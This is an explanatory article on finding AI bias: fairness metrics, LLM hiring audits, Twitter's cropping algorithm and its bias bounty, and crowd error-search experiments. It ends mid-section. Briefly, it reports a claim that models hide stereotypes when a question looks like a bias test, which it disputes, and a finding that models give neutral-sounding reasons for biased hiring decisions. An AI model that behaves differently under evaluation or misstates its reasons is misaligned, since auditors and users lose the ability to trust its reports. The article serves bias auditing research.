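# Crowd Review of AI Systems for Bias That Automated Tests Miss

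## What automated bias tests measure and what they can miss

An AI system is biased if it treats or portrays some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Developers, researchers and regulators look for bias mostly with automated bias tests, which run chosen inputs through a system and compute a chosen measure of difference between groups. Lay auditors, who are people without technical training in AI, also find biased outputs, either by chance while using a product or because a company or research team has invited or paid them to look. A crowd audit combines the findings or judgements of many lay auditors.

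An AI system causes allocation harm when it distributes jobs, loans, information or other resources differently across groups. It causes representational harm through how it portrays a group, for example with a stereotype, whether or not anyone in the group loses a job or loan as a result. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for measuring fairness, adds quality-of-service harm, such as facial recognition failing more often on people with dark skin. Most standard measures cover allocation and errors because auditors can count them.

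### How a test works

To test job application screening software for bias, an auditor decides which groups to compare, assembles a set of applications and picks a measure. The auditor then runs the software, records each decision with the applicant's group, and compares the groups. If the software selects 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45. The demographic parity difference is the highest rate minus the lowest, here 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so group B's ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Equal rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

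In US employment practice, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) publishes this "four-fifths rule" in guidelines that date from 1978. Under these guidelines, a gap beyond the threshold may mean little when the numbers are small, and a gap within it may still matter. If both groups in the example had the same chance of selection, luck would produce a gap at least as wide as 60 against 45 about four times in a hundred. With 12 out of 20 selected from one group and 9 out of 20 from the other, the ratio is still 0.75, but luck would produce a gap at least that wide about four times in ten.

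Fairlearn objects that developers often treat passing the rule as general proof that a system is fair, although the rule has no validity outside US employment law and doesn't prove illegal discrimination even there. Its legal standing is now uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines, under which an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent, are unconstitutional. The EEOC has proposed to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule and projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Experts interviewed for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep running the analysis.

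Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were correct. Suppose exactly 60 applicants in group A and 45 in group B are qualified, and the software selects all of them and no one else. The demographic parity difference is still 0.15. But the equalized odds difference is 0, because equalized odds compares the groups' true positive rates (the share of qualified people selected) and false positive rates (the share of unqualified people selected), which are the same for both groups. Equal opportunity compares only the true positive rates. Calibration requires a prediction to mean the same thing in each group, so if 70% of the people marked as suitable in one group turn out to be suitable, the same must be true in the other. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders sort the usual measures into families based on outcomes, errors and calibration in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing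 can change how we understand*. Choosing among these measures is partly a moral judgement. Error rates are a fair standard only if the record of who was "qualified" is fair, and past employers may have judged that badly.

The result of a bias test depends as much on how the data are grouped as on the formula. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted a larger share of male than female graduate applicants. According to Fairlearn, researchers who examined each department separately found a bias against women in only four of 85 departments and a bias against men in six. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into.

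### Other common designs

Real applicants differ in many ways besides their group, so many auditors change only a name or a group label in an otherwise identical input. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. They asked 14 large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) whether to give each applicant a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

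Stereotype benchmarks test a model with a fixed set of questions. In BBQ, one of the best known, the model chooses from several answers, and the context is sometimes ambiguous and sometimes clear (*When LLMs Imagine People*, 2026). For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them forgot a password. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps picking the old man is relying on a stereotype. Other tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to biased and unbiased text. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) criticise these tests in *BiasFreeBench* because users read responses, not probabilities.

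Free-form answers have no answer key, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores other models' outputs. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, 2026) audited seven models and used an LLM judge for three of its seven tasks. In detecting stereotypes, the judge agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but the judge and the humans still differed on some outputs.

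### Four ways to miss bias

All of these designs depend on choices people make before the test runs. A test can miss bias because nobody thought of the group or the harm, because the data lack the group label, because the test inputs differ from real use, or because the scorer scores the output incorrectly.

An image generator can draw men and women equally often but show them in different jobs. For example, a developer might request 100 pictures of hospital staff, count 50 men and 50 women, and pass the system, even though all 50 women are nurses and the men are surgeons, managers and porters. If the developer also counted occupation, the share drawn as nurses would be 1.0 among the women and 0 among the men, the largest difference possible. The first count was accurate, but it missed this difference because nobody had thought to count anything besides gender.

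*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case in which a product team spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious sites as "churches".

Models may show the least bias toward the groups that researchers test most. Kumar and colleagues scored how often models chose the stereotyped answer to a question, with 0.5 meaning no systematic preference. Caste, for which they counted one published benchmark, scored 0.727 on average, and race, with seven benchmarks, scored 0.606. They do not say that the lack of benchmarks causes the difference, since Western training data could also explain it. The uncertainty ranges for caste and race also overlap, so the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest.

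Official tests fix the list of groups in advance. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires a yearly independent audit of certain hiring tools, with impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. An employer can comply without any check for age or disability bias, and the auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Comparing selection rates also doesn't show what kept people from applying. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and 1 of 2 female candidates passes a test of selection rates perfectly.

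Even a well-chosen measure is useless when nobody knows who belongs to which group. Galdon Clavell and colleagues observe that companies seldom collect this information once a system is in use, and applicants may decline to give it. Under the New York rule, people of unknown category appear in the published results only as a total. Leaving them out of the group rates can change the results substantially. In the earlier example, 45 of the 100 applicants in group B were selected. If 20 of the rejected applicants had left the question about their group blank, the recorded rate would be 45 out of 80, or 0.56, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.94 even though no decision had changed. Official sources of group data may shrink as well. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the workforce reports that employers and other organisations file with it, including the EEO-1, from which New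 York takes its categories.

A test can also cover the right groups and still miss bias because its inputs differ from those that people later supply. Twitter said it had tested its automatic image cropping for bias, but users later found that it favoured white faces. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias in simple hiring tests that instructed the models not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then kept those instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12%, in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates.

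The form of the question can have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini outright to pick between groups for a role or resource. It refused 22.9% of those prompts and chose the stereotyped option in every answer it gave. When it completed sentences about the same groups, it refused 1.6% and its score fell to 0.574. Their paper argues that models suppress stereotypes when a question is obviously a bias test and reproduce them when it is not, but these results show the opposite pattern. They do support the narrower claim that a model's score on one type of question is a poor guide to its score on another. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a further limit of multiple-choice tests, which is that fixed answers cannot reproduce the range of real conversations. Once most new models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it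 no longer distinguishes between them.

Finally, a scorer may pass biased output that appears in the test results. Karvonen and Marks had models explain their hiring decisions and found that they gave neutral-sounding reasons even where the decisions differed by race or gender. The bias showed only when decisions were compared across groups, so a judge reading the explanations one at a time would miss it. *BiasScope* (2026) lists several weaknesses of LLM judges, including a preference for answers that are more detailed, carry an explanation or follow a familiar format, even when these features add nothing. Such a preference might raise the score of a polished answer that contains a stereotype, although the list concerns judging in general and not stereotypes. Scorers can also flag answers that are not biased. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*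 (2025) warns that a benchmark may mark an answer as biased when it fits common belief in its context, and that the benchmark may carry its writers' biases.

### What lay auditors can do

Ordinary users bring inputs, backgrounds and worries that a system's testers may not share. Shen and colleagues argue that formal audits fail partly because the people who run them lack the experience to know where to look. A Muslim user who uploads a photograph of a mosque can notice that the system calls it a "church" without knowing any theory of fairness. But the same user may not be good at all four jobs an audit involves: finding a case, judging whether a given output is biased, ranking cases by how serious they are, and reporting a case so that someone else can reproduce it and act on it.

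Finding biased outputs takes persistence and luck, and one good discovery can make up for many failed attempts, but judging outputs takes consistency. Researchers describe a reviewer's judgments with a hit rate, the share of biased outputs the reviewer flags, and a false alarm rate, the share of unbiased outputs the reviewer wrongly flags. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are biased, a reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 16 biased outputs and 98 unbiased ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. This reviewer would be valuable to a team that wants leads and has time to check them, but would be a poor choice for deciding which outputs to block.

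Ranking is harder to check, because people who agree that two outputs are biased may disagree about which is worse, and there is no correct answer to check against. Combining many opinions does not always help. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies that had involved users in auditing. The practitioners worried that a majority vote could hide the bias they were looking for. If one reviewer in ten recognises a phrase as an insult to their community, the other nine outvote that reviewer. The practitioners also struggled to turn users' reports into product changes. A screenshot without the input, the settings or any comparison may show a real problem but give an engineer little information for fixing it.

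One striking output does not establish a systemic inequality, which is a disadvantage that recurs for a group across many outputs or systems. The same system may produce equally striking outputs against other groups. Gao and colleagues found 443 pairs in which GPT-3.5-turbo accepted the Black-named applicant and rejected an otherwise identical White-named one. A user who came across one of these pairs would have had real evidence about that decision, but would have been wrong to infer that the model favoured Black applicants overall. Collecting more examples helps only if the collection is not selective, and people tend to share outputs that surprise or anger them. According to Fairlearn, comparing more subgroups also makes it more likely that one of them will fail a measure by chance.

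To show a systemic inequality, an auditor has to run comparable inputs many times, count the results for each group, and test several systems if the claim is about more than one. A single output can still do harm. Shen and colleagues list the case of a programmer who found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of his Black friends as "gorillas". People could see that the label was demeaning without any statistics, but finding out how often the app made the error, and about whom, would have taken a test on many more photographs.

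## Twitter's image cropping, 2020 to 2021

Twitter showed photographs in its timeline as previews of a fixed shape, so its software had to choose which part of a tall or wide picture to keep. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) explains that from 2018 the company made this choice with a saliency model, which was trained on recordings of people's eye movements to predict where people will look first.

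In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, the Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) describe how the software crops a picture. The model lays a grid over the picture and scores each point. People, objects, text and areas of strong contrast usually score high. The software then trims either the height or the width to keep the single highest-scoring point in the preview. If the left and right halves have almost the same scores, it crops to the centre instead. When two people stand far apart, the preview may have room for only one of them.

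Twitter had tested the model for bias before launch, using nearly the same method that users later made widely known. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff joined two faces into one picture in random order and recorded which face contained the point the model scored highest. They compared White with Black, White with Indian, White with Asian, and male with female faces, 200 times for each pairing, and found no racial or gender bias. Twitter did not publish the method at the time and later called this an oversight.

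The first test compared the right groups, but 200 trials were too few to reliably detect a small difference. Even if the model had no preference, one group could easily win 55% of the trials by chance. Twitter's researchers later found that the model chose white faces over Black ones 54% of the time on other photographs. If the true rate in the first test was also 54%, a test with 200 trials would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

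### How users found the problem

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, was tweeting about the video-call service Zoom, which had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Madland posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland. When Madland flipped the picture to swap the faces' positions, the preview still showed Madland.

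The next day the programmer Tony Arcieri posted very tall pictures with the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at one end, Barack Obama at the other and white space between them. The preview showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom. Within two days people had retweeted the post more than 76,000 times, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020).

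Some users suggested that the model was responding to McConnell's red tie. Arcieri swapped the two men's ties, and the crop still showed McConnell. When Arcieri inverted the picture's colours, the crop showed Obama. Shen and colleagues recount that other people ran their own versions with different backgrounds and contrast levels, and with cartoon characters and dogs. Some results suggested a cause other than skin colour. Engadget's *Twitter has 'more analysis to do' after algorithm shows possible racial bias* reported that one user got a different result by giving Obama a higher-contrast smile, and that the scientist Matt Blaze noticed that the model's results seemed to vary.

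Users with no access to the model began changing one feature at a time within a weekend, which is a sound way to rule out an explanation. But nearly all of them worked with a handful of photographs, and one user objected that single examples couldn't show a systematic preference. The researcher Vinay Prabhu then ran 92 trials using the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits made for research. The model cropped to the Black face more often than the white one, the opposite of what most users were reporting. With so few trials, though, a gap of less than about ten percentage points could be luck.

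Twitter first replied that its own tests had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had more analysis to do. On 1 October it promised to rely less on the model and to give users more control over their previews.

An older complaint about gender attracted far less attention. In January 2019 the technology site VentureBeat tweeted a picture of two women and two men who worked in AI, and the preview cut off both women's heads and showed their chests. A user pointed this out, but few others joined in and almost nobody ran further tests. The complaint resurfaced in September 2020 and drew over a thousand likes, but again little testing. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement had made users more alert to racial bias, and that the face-pair pictures were easier to copy and adapt. They leave the question open because another thread about gender got a much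 bigger response that November.

### Who tested and who reacted

Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for this kind of activity, in which people notice, question and test a system's behaviour while using it. In their account, an audit starts when someone comes across a problem. Others then draw attention to it, users propose and test explanations, and in some cases the company makes a change. An audit can skip any of these phases or stop early.

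Users' correct findings about a system do not always get attention. Users of the hotel site Booking.com found that the lowest possible marks in every category still produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10, but they had no way to talk to each other on the site and the discovery got little publicity. Business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. They had forums in which to organise and attracted wide coverage, although they never proved the claim and their lawsuits failed.

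In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues measured how participants divided the work. They collected 17,984 tweets about four cases, labelled 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The cropping case accounted for 11,323 tweets by 10,160 people, about 94% of whom posted only once. The busiest day came three days after Madland's first post.

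Of the 11,323 tweets in the cropping case, 69% were short emotional reactions, labeled "escalation" in the study. About 10% (roughly 1,100) offered evidence, 8% put the matter in a wider context, 6% proposed an explanation or a test, and 5% passed on links or invited others to look. A small team would produce far fewer pieces of evidence in a few days, but many of the 1,100 tweets repeated the same few comparisons.

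Few people ran tests, probably because testing took effort. Anyone could react to Arcieri's pictures in seconds, but a new test meant finding two suitable photographs, building a long image and posting it. Evidence made up a larger share of the tweets about products that people could test just by using them. It made up 52% of the tweets about ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people how an image classifier labelled their photographs, and 72.5% of those about Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as old paintings and often made people of colour look white. For the Apple Card, a credit card that users suspected of bias against women, a test meant applying for credit, and 85% of the tweets passed on news or information.

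These shares are approximate. The classifier used only the text of each tweet, so it may have counted a test picture posted with a joke as a reaction. The collection also seems to be incomplete, or to count retweets differently from Twitter's public figures, because its total of 10,926 retweets for the cropping case is far below what PetaPixel reported for Arcieri's first post alone.

Li and colleagues argue that the one-tweet reactions mattered because they brought the case to the attention of journalists and then the company. This is plausible, but they measured who posted what, which cannot establish why Twitter acted. They also found that seven of the ten most prolific posters had technical or research backgrounds. According to Shen and colleagues, few participants knew much about cropping algorithms, but the most prolific posters were not typical of Twitter's users.

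### Twitter's follow-up study

Yee and colleagues tested whether the users' examples reflected a general pattern. They built a dataset called WikiCeleb, with 4,073 photographs of celebrities, and took each person's gender and ethnic group from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They then grouped the ethnic labels into broad racial categories and dropped small groups, which left photographs of 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men.

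These four groups give six pairings. For each pairing, the researchers drew one photograph at random from each group, placed the two side by side, ran the model and recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing. Under demographic parity, each group's photograph would contain that point half the time.

The model favoured white faces in 54% of comparisons between white and Black people, and women in 58% of comparisons between women and men. The study therefore supported the users' main claim, that the model favoured white faces, although the average preference was much weaker than the viral pictures suggested. It also contradicted some users' claim that the model favoured men over women.

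Some gaps between subgroups were larger than the overall averages. The algorithm favored white women over Black women 57% of the time, and white men over Black men 52% of the time. The widest reported gap was between white women and Black men, at 63.5% to 36.5%. If the four-fifths rule were applied to photographs, the impact ratio for race overall (0.85) would pass, but the ratio for Black women compared with white women (0.75) would fail.

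The study's margin of error of one percentage point accounts only for random sampling within the dataset. In each pairing that involved white women, the 10,000 draws used each of the 213 photographs of white women about 47 times. A different set of photographs could give quite different results.

Outside researchers Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane provided a comparison in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*. They copied the format of Arcieri's picture, a strip 3,000 pixels tall with a face at each end and white space between them. They used portraits from the Chicago Face Database with neutral expressions and similar lighting, and tested 500 pictures for each of the six pairings. Twitter's model showed much stronger preferences in this format.

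| Comparison | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White faces over Black faces | 54% | 70% |
| Women over men | 58% | 66% |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women over Black men | 63.5% | 90% |

The first two rows for Prabhu and colleagues each pool the counts from four pairings. Shen and colleagues say that Twitter's original test failed because people used the tool in ways the team had not anticipated. The gaps in the table were larger for the tall format, which gives this explanation some support, although the two studies also used different photographs. But the team had anticipated pictures of two people, and a larger version of its own test might have caught the problem.

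Prabhu and colleagues caution against treating any of these percentages as a fixed property of the model. The results shifted radically when they changed the picture's shape, lighting or background, and they write that someone could choose a set-up to support almost any conclusion. They also tested the cropping tools that Google and Apple offer to developers. On Arcieri's picture, Google's tool would have chosen Obama, and Apple's would have focused on McConnell's red tie.

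To find the cause of the preferences, Yee and colleagues scored each photograph alone and then compared the highest scores. Women still scored higher than men, but the preference for white faces shrank among women and reversed among men, so that preference depended partly on how a face looked beside another photograph. The researchers suggest that the model responds to contrast. Most WikiCeleb photographs have dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and make-up may add contrast to women's faces. They call this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the outcome.

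Contrast with the background cannot be the whole explanation. It seemed to fit Prabhu's 92 trials, where the backgrounds were white and the crop favored Black faces more often. But the later, much larger test used faces from the same database, again with white space between them, and the crop favored white faces.

### How picking one point enlarges small differences

The software always used the highest-scoring point, however narrow its lead. Programmers call this operation "argmax", and Yee and colleagues call its effect argmax bias. Suppose two faces in a picture score 0.51 and 0.49. A random choice weighted by score would show the first face in 51% of previews, but argmax shows it in all of them. If one group's faces score only slightly higher in 58 out of 100 pictures, that group still gets 58 of the previews.

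Sharing can enlarge the effect further. If a thousand people post the same photograph of a public event, every preview shows the same person, and viewers may come to associate the event with that person alone. The researchers give the example of a picture from a VentureBeat article about four AI experts, apparently the one behind the 2019 complaint. Using the point with the second-highest score instead of the highest would have moved the crop from the bottom of the picture to the top. The researchers argue that argmax bias can widen the gaps between groups, but they did not measure by how much.

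Choosing randomly among high-scoring points would reduce the effect, but users could no longer predict how a picture would look. An average of several points might land in the empty space between two people. The paper also considers not cropping at all and letting users pick the point themselves, which gives them full control but adds a step.

### The complaint about women's bodies

Users had also complained that the tool cropped pictures of women to their chests or legs. To test this, Yee and colleagues randomly chose 100 tall photographs of women and 100 of men, all with more than one high-scoring area. At most three crops in each group were not centred on the head, and in those the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt or a badge. A smaller check, on ten photographs of each gender with more exposed skin, gave similar results. The researchers found no evidence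 that the model focused on women's bodies as such.

Prabhu and colleagues started instead from the kind of picture that users had complained about. Many of these came from red-carpet events, where celebrities pose in front of a wall of company logos. The team collected 336 full-length photographs of women at such events and looked at each crop. Twitter's tool centred the crop on the body in 138 of them (41%), and the rate ranged from 19% to 79% between albums. Google's tool cut into the face in three of the 336, and Apple's saliency model did so in none.

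The two studies agree about the cause, since the highest-scoring point in the red-carpet pictures usually lay on a logo or an accessory. They differ about how often the failure occurred because they sampled different pictures. The company's random sample gave a fair idea of celebrity photographs in general but missed the red-carpet setting, where the failure was common. The users were right about that setting, but Prabhu and colleagues included no men, so their result does not show that the tool treated women worse than men photographed in front of the same logos.

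Equal rates would not have settled the matter for Yee and colleagues. People who see a picture cropped to a woman's chest don't know that the software was following a logo, and the crop repeats a long history of treating women as sexual objects. A crop to a man's shirt number does not carry the same meaning. The test compared how often the software cropped out heads in each group, so it could not detect this difference.

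The researchers make a similar point about race. Demographic parity treats appearing in the preview as a benefit, but whether it is one depends on the picture. If a photograph shows a darker-skinned and a lighter-skinned person, being shown in the preview means something different when the caption is about software engineers than when it is about criminals. A model could choose each group half the time and still make harmful choices in both kinds of picture.

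Their last objection is that fairness measures test whether the model distributes its choices evenly, but not whether a model should be choosing at all. Someone who posts a photograph may want a particular person or detail in view for reasons the software cannot detect. They therefore recommend replacing the model with something that lets users decide. This recommendation is a value judgement. The measured gaps alone would not have led to it, since a company could have responded to a 54% rate by adjusting the model until it reached 50%.

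### The August 2021 bias bounty

Both the users' complaints and the company's study had focused on race and gender. To find other problems, Twitter held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its machine learning ethics team, had thought of it three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The team had about four weeks to plan the contest, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021).

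Twitter gave entrants the saliency model and the code that cropped each image around the model's highest-scoring point. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a site where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, could enter between 30 July and 6 August (Twitter, *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, 2021). Entrants had to design their own assessment and combine numbers with an argument about harm. Four judges scored the entries by the type of harm, the damage it could do and the number of people it could affect. The rubric covered both deliberate harm and harm from ordinary posts. The prizes totalled $7,000, including $3,500 for first place.

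Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won. According to The Verge Today, Kulynych used StyleGAN2, a program that generates realistic faces, to produce versions of faces that differed in skin colour, slimness and how feminine they looked. Kulynych ran them through Twitter's model to see which ones it ranked higher. The method resembles hiring tests that change only an applicant's name, but it is less controlled because changing one feature of a generated face may also change others.

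Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that the model preferred slim, young, smooth-skinned and stereotypically feminine faces with light or warm skin. The preferences for youth and slimness were new findings, since Twitter's study had not looked at age or body shape and WikiCeleb had no labels for them.

The second-placed entry, from the team Halt AI, found that the model tended to crop out older people, including those with white or grey hair. It also found a problem involving people with disabilities, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. The researcher Roya Pakzad took third place by showing that the model favoured English over Arabic script in pictures containing text. Another outside test, the *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, used photographs of homes and possessions labelled by household income and found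 that the model favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms.

Like noticing the mosques labelled as "churches", the idea of testing Arabic script probably owed more to background than to technical skill. During a public discussion of the contest, a member of Twitter's team said people had asked about caste bias, which The Verge Today notes might not occur to developers in California. But while lay auditors had made their discoveries in 2020 using only the app, contest entrants had to run a neural network and design a study, and the winner came from a university laboratory for security and privacy. The contest is therefore better evidence for bringing in outsiders than for the abilities of lay auditors.

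### What happened to the feature

Twitter had begun to reduce its use of automatic cropping before the bounty opened. In March 2021 it started testing phone apps that showed photographs of standard proportions in full. In May it released the change to everyone, along with a preview of how a picture would look once posted. Twitter wrote in its explanation of the change that "how to crop an image is a decision best made by people".

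Twitter phased out the algorithm gradually, though Li and colleagues write that the company removed it altogether. The Verge Today reported around the time of the bounty that Twitter's website still used it on desktop computers. That September, a spokesperson said Twitter had "mostly eliminated" the saliency model from its service, according to a ZDNet report carried in Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*.

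## Experiments that compare human search with automated checks

Twitter's users and researchers tested different photographs, in different numbers and with different resources, so their results don't show which approach finds more errors for the same effort. A few experiments have compared human search with a standard check under controlled conditions. Most studied errors in general rather than bias, and the best known predates modern language models.

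### Why random samples miss rare errors

Many classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, and developers often look for errors where the score is low. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, calls these uncertain cases "known unknowns". An unknown unknown is an error that a model makes with high confidence and that its developers have no reason to look for. Concentrating on low scores steers reviewers away from such errors.

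Random sampling doesn't have this fault, but it seldom finds rare errors. If a system makes a particular error once in every 10,000 items, a random sample of 1,000 items has only about a 10% chance of containing even one such error (1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095). To raise that chance to 95%, a team would have to check about 30,000 items.

Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech on the web, where fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, then in a random sample of 20,000 pages it will miss about one of the roughly 20 hateful pages and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers checking the sample would see many errors, but almost none would be missed hateful pages, which matter most to advertisers because their adverts could appear beside racist text.

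Someone with a good idea of where to look can avoid this problem. Suppose the classifier misses one in five pages that insult people with dwarfism. A random sample would almost never include such a page, but a person who suspects the weakness, searches for these pages and reads ten of them has an 89% chance of finding at least one miss. The advantage comes entirely from the guess, so a person who guesses wrong may find nothing.

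### Paying people to beat a classifier

Attenberg and colleagues tested this kind of search on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to submit the addresses of web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Student interns, acting as trusted reviewers, then decided what each page contained.

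The researchers needed several attempts to design the payment rule. At first workers earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error, but they had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had found one. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's answer immediately. Workers began submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages that it had missed. Some cheated by sending random pages and insisting that the classifier had misjudged them.

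The researchers therefore split the work into two tasks, one for each type of error, which let them reject irrelevant submissions quickly. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so workers earned the most for errors that developers were least likely to know about. A worker earned the full 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong with nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less if its confidence was lower, such as 75%. Workers also earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier got right but with low confidence.

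For comparison, reviewers checked a stratified random sample. The researchers divided the range of confidence scores into equal bands and drew the same number of pages from each. This method finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes more uncertain cases.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the stratified sample | Errors among pages submitted by workers |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | just over 25% |
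| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The workers and the stratified sample also turned up different kinds of errors. In about a quarter of the errors that the workers found, or about six or seven per hundred submissions, the classifier had marked an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. In most errors from the stratified sample, the classifier had been unsure.

These percentages favour the workers, who could look at the classifier's answer and drop a page before submitting it, while reviewers had to count every page in the sample. The dropped pages don't appear in the 25% or 27%. The experiment shows that untrained people could find confident errors that the usual check mostly missed, but not that they did so for less money or in less time, because Attenberg and colleagues report errors only per page.

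To test whether the workers had found isolated oddities or recurring weaknesses, the researchers also trained new models on the workers' cases. These models could learn a consistent pattern from the cases. They did poorly on the errors from the sample, and vice versa, so the two methods had found different kinds of errors. However, the consistency may partly reflect the payment rule, because a worker who discovers one type of page that earns 50 cents has an incentive to submit more of the same.

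The experiment counted wrong classifications but did not compare groups, so it can't show whether the classifier protected some communities less well than others. The paper mentions hatred of people with dwarfism as a real but rare type of hate speech, but doesn't report how often the classifier missed it.

### Whether people still have an advantage

Ipeirotis later explained the result in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. He said that machines assume a "closed world", limited to the data they have, while people can think of cases missing from it. This reasonably described the classifiers of that time. Researchers later combined the two approaches. In Vandenhof's *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), software learns readable rules that approximate when a model gives confident answers, and workers look for examples that contradict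 those rules.

Language models can now propose missing cases too. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2025) compared 168 people with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then. The researchers trained two smaller models on three tasks and used attack software to alter words or letters until the models made confident errors. The people and GPT-3.5 Turbo each received such errors, described possible causes, suggested a different weakness, and wrote new training examples. The researchers then retrained the smaller models and counted the remaining confident errors.

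Averaged over all the tests, the people's examples reduced confident errors by 21.7% and the language model's by 23.4%. The results varied widely between tasks. When the task was to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, the people's examples reduced confident errors by about 44% and the language model's by 28%. On film reviews, the reductions were 19% and 24%. On a less familiar task, matching questions with sentences, they were 3% and 19%, and several participants had not fully understood what to do. In one test on that task, the people's examples increased the number of confident errors.

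One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which the language model had missed. A company hopes to get rare insights like this from a crowd, but the human work cost $1,072, compared with $46 for the same number of examples from the language model. On an equal budget, the language model could have produced about 23 times as many examples, although nobody tested whether more would have helped. The experiment measured how well people and the language model could each help repair known errors, and none of the tasks concerned bias. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the result is weak evidence for any lasting human advantage.

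### Spotting differences in unlabelled charts

Tupakula and Shamsuddin (2025), in *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment*, asked people to look at charts of red and blue dots and say whether the two groups looked different. The dots represented data such as salaries, but the charts had no axis labels, units or scales, and did not name the groups. Participants believed they were playing a game of "Spot the Difference". The researchers designed the task this way to keep people's existing beliefs about men, women or older workers from affecting their answers.

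The questions were yes-or-no, but their wording varied. Some people were asked "Do these two groups look visually similar?" and others whether they noticed a difference. People reported a difference more often when the question emphasised one. The researchers did not systematically balance the wordings across participants, so they could not separate the effect of wording from the effects of the charts or the participants.

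The researchers combined the answers by majority vote on each chart. They then ran a t-test, which checks whether the gap between two averages is larger than chance would readily explain. A chart counted as a confirmed case only if most people saw a difference and the test gave a p-value below 0.05.

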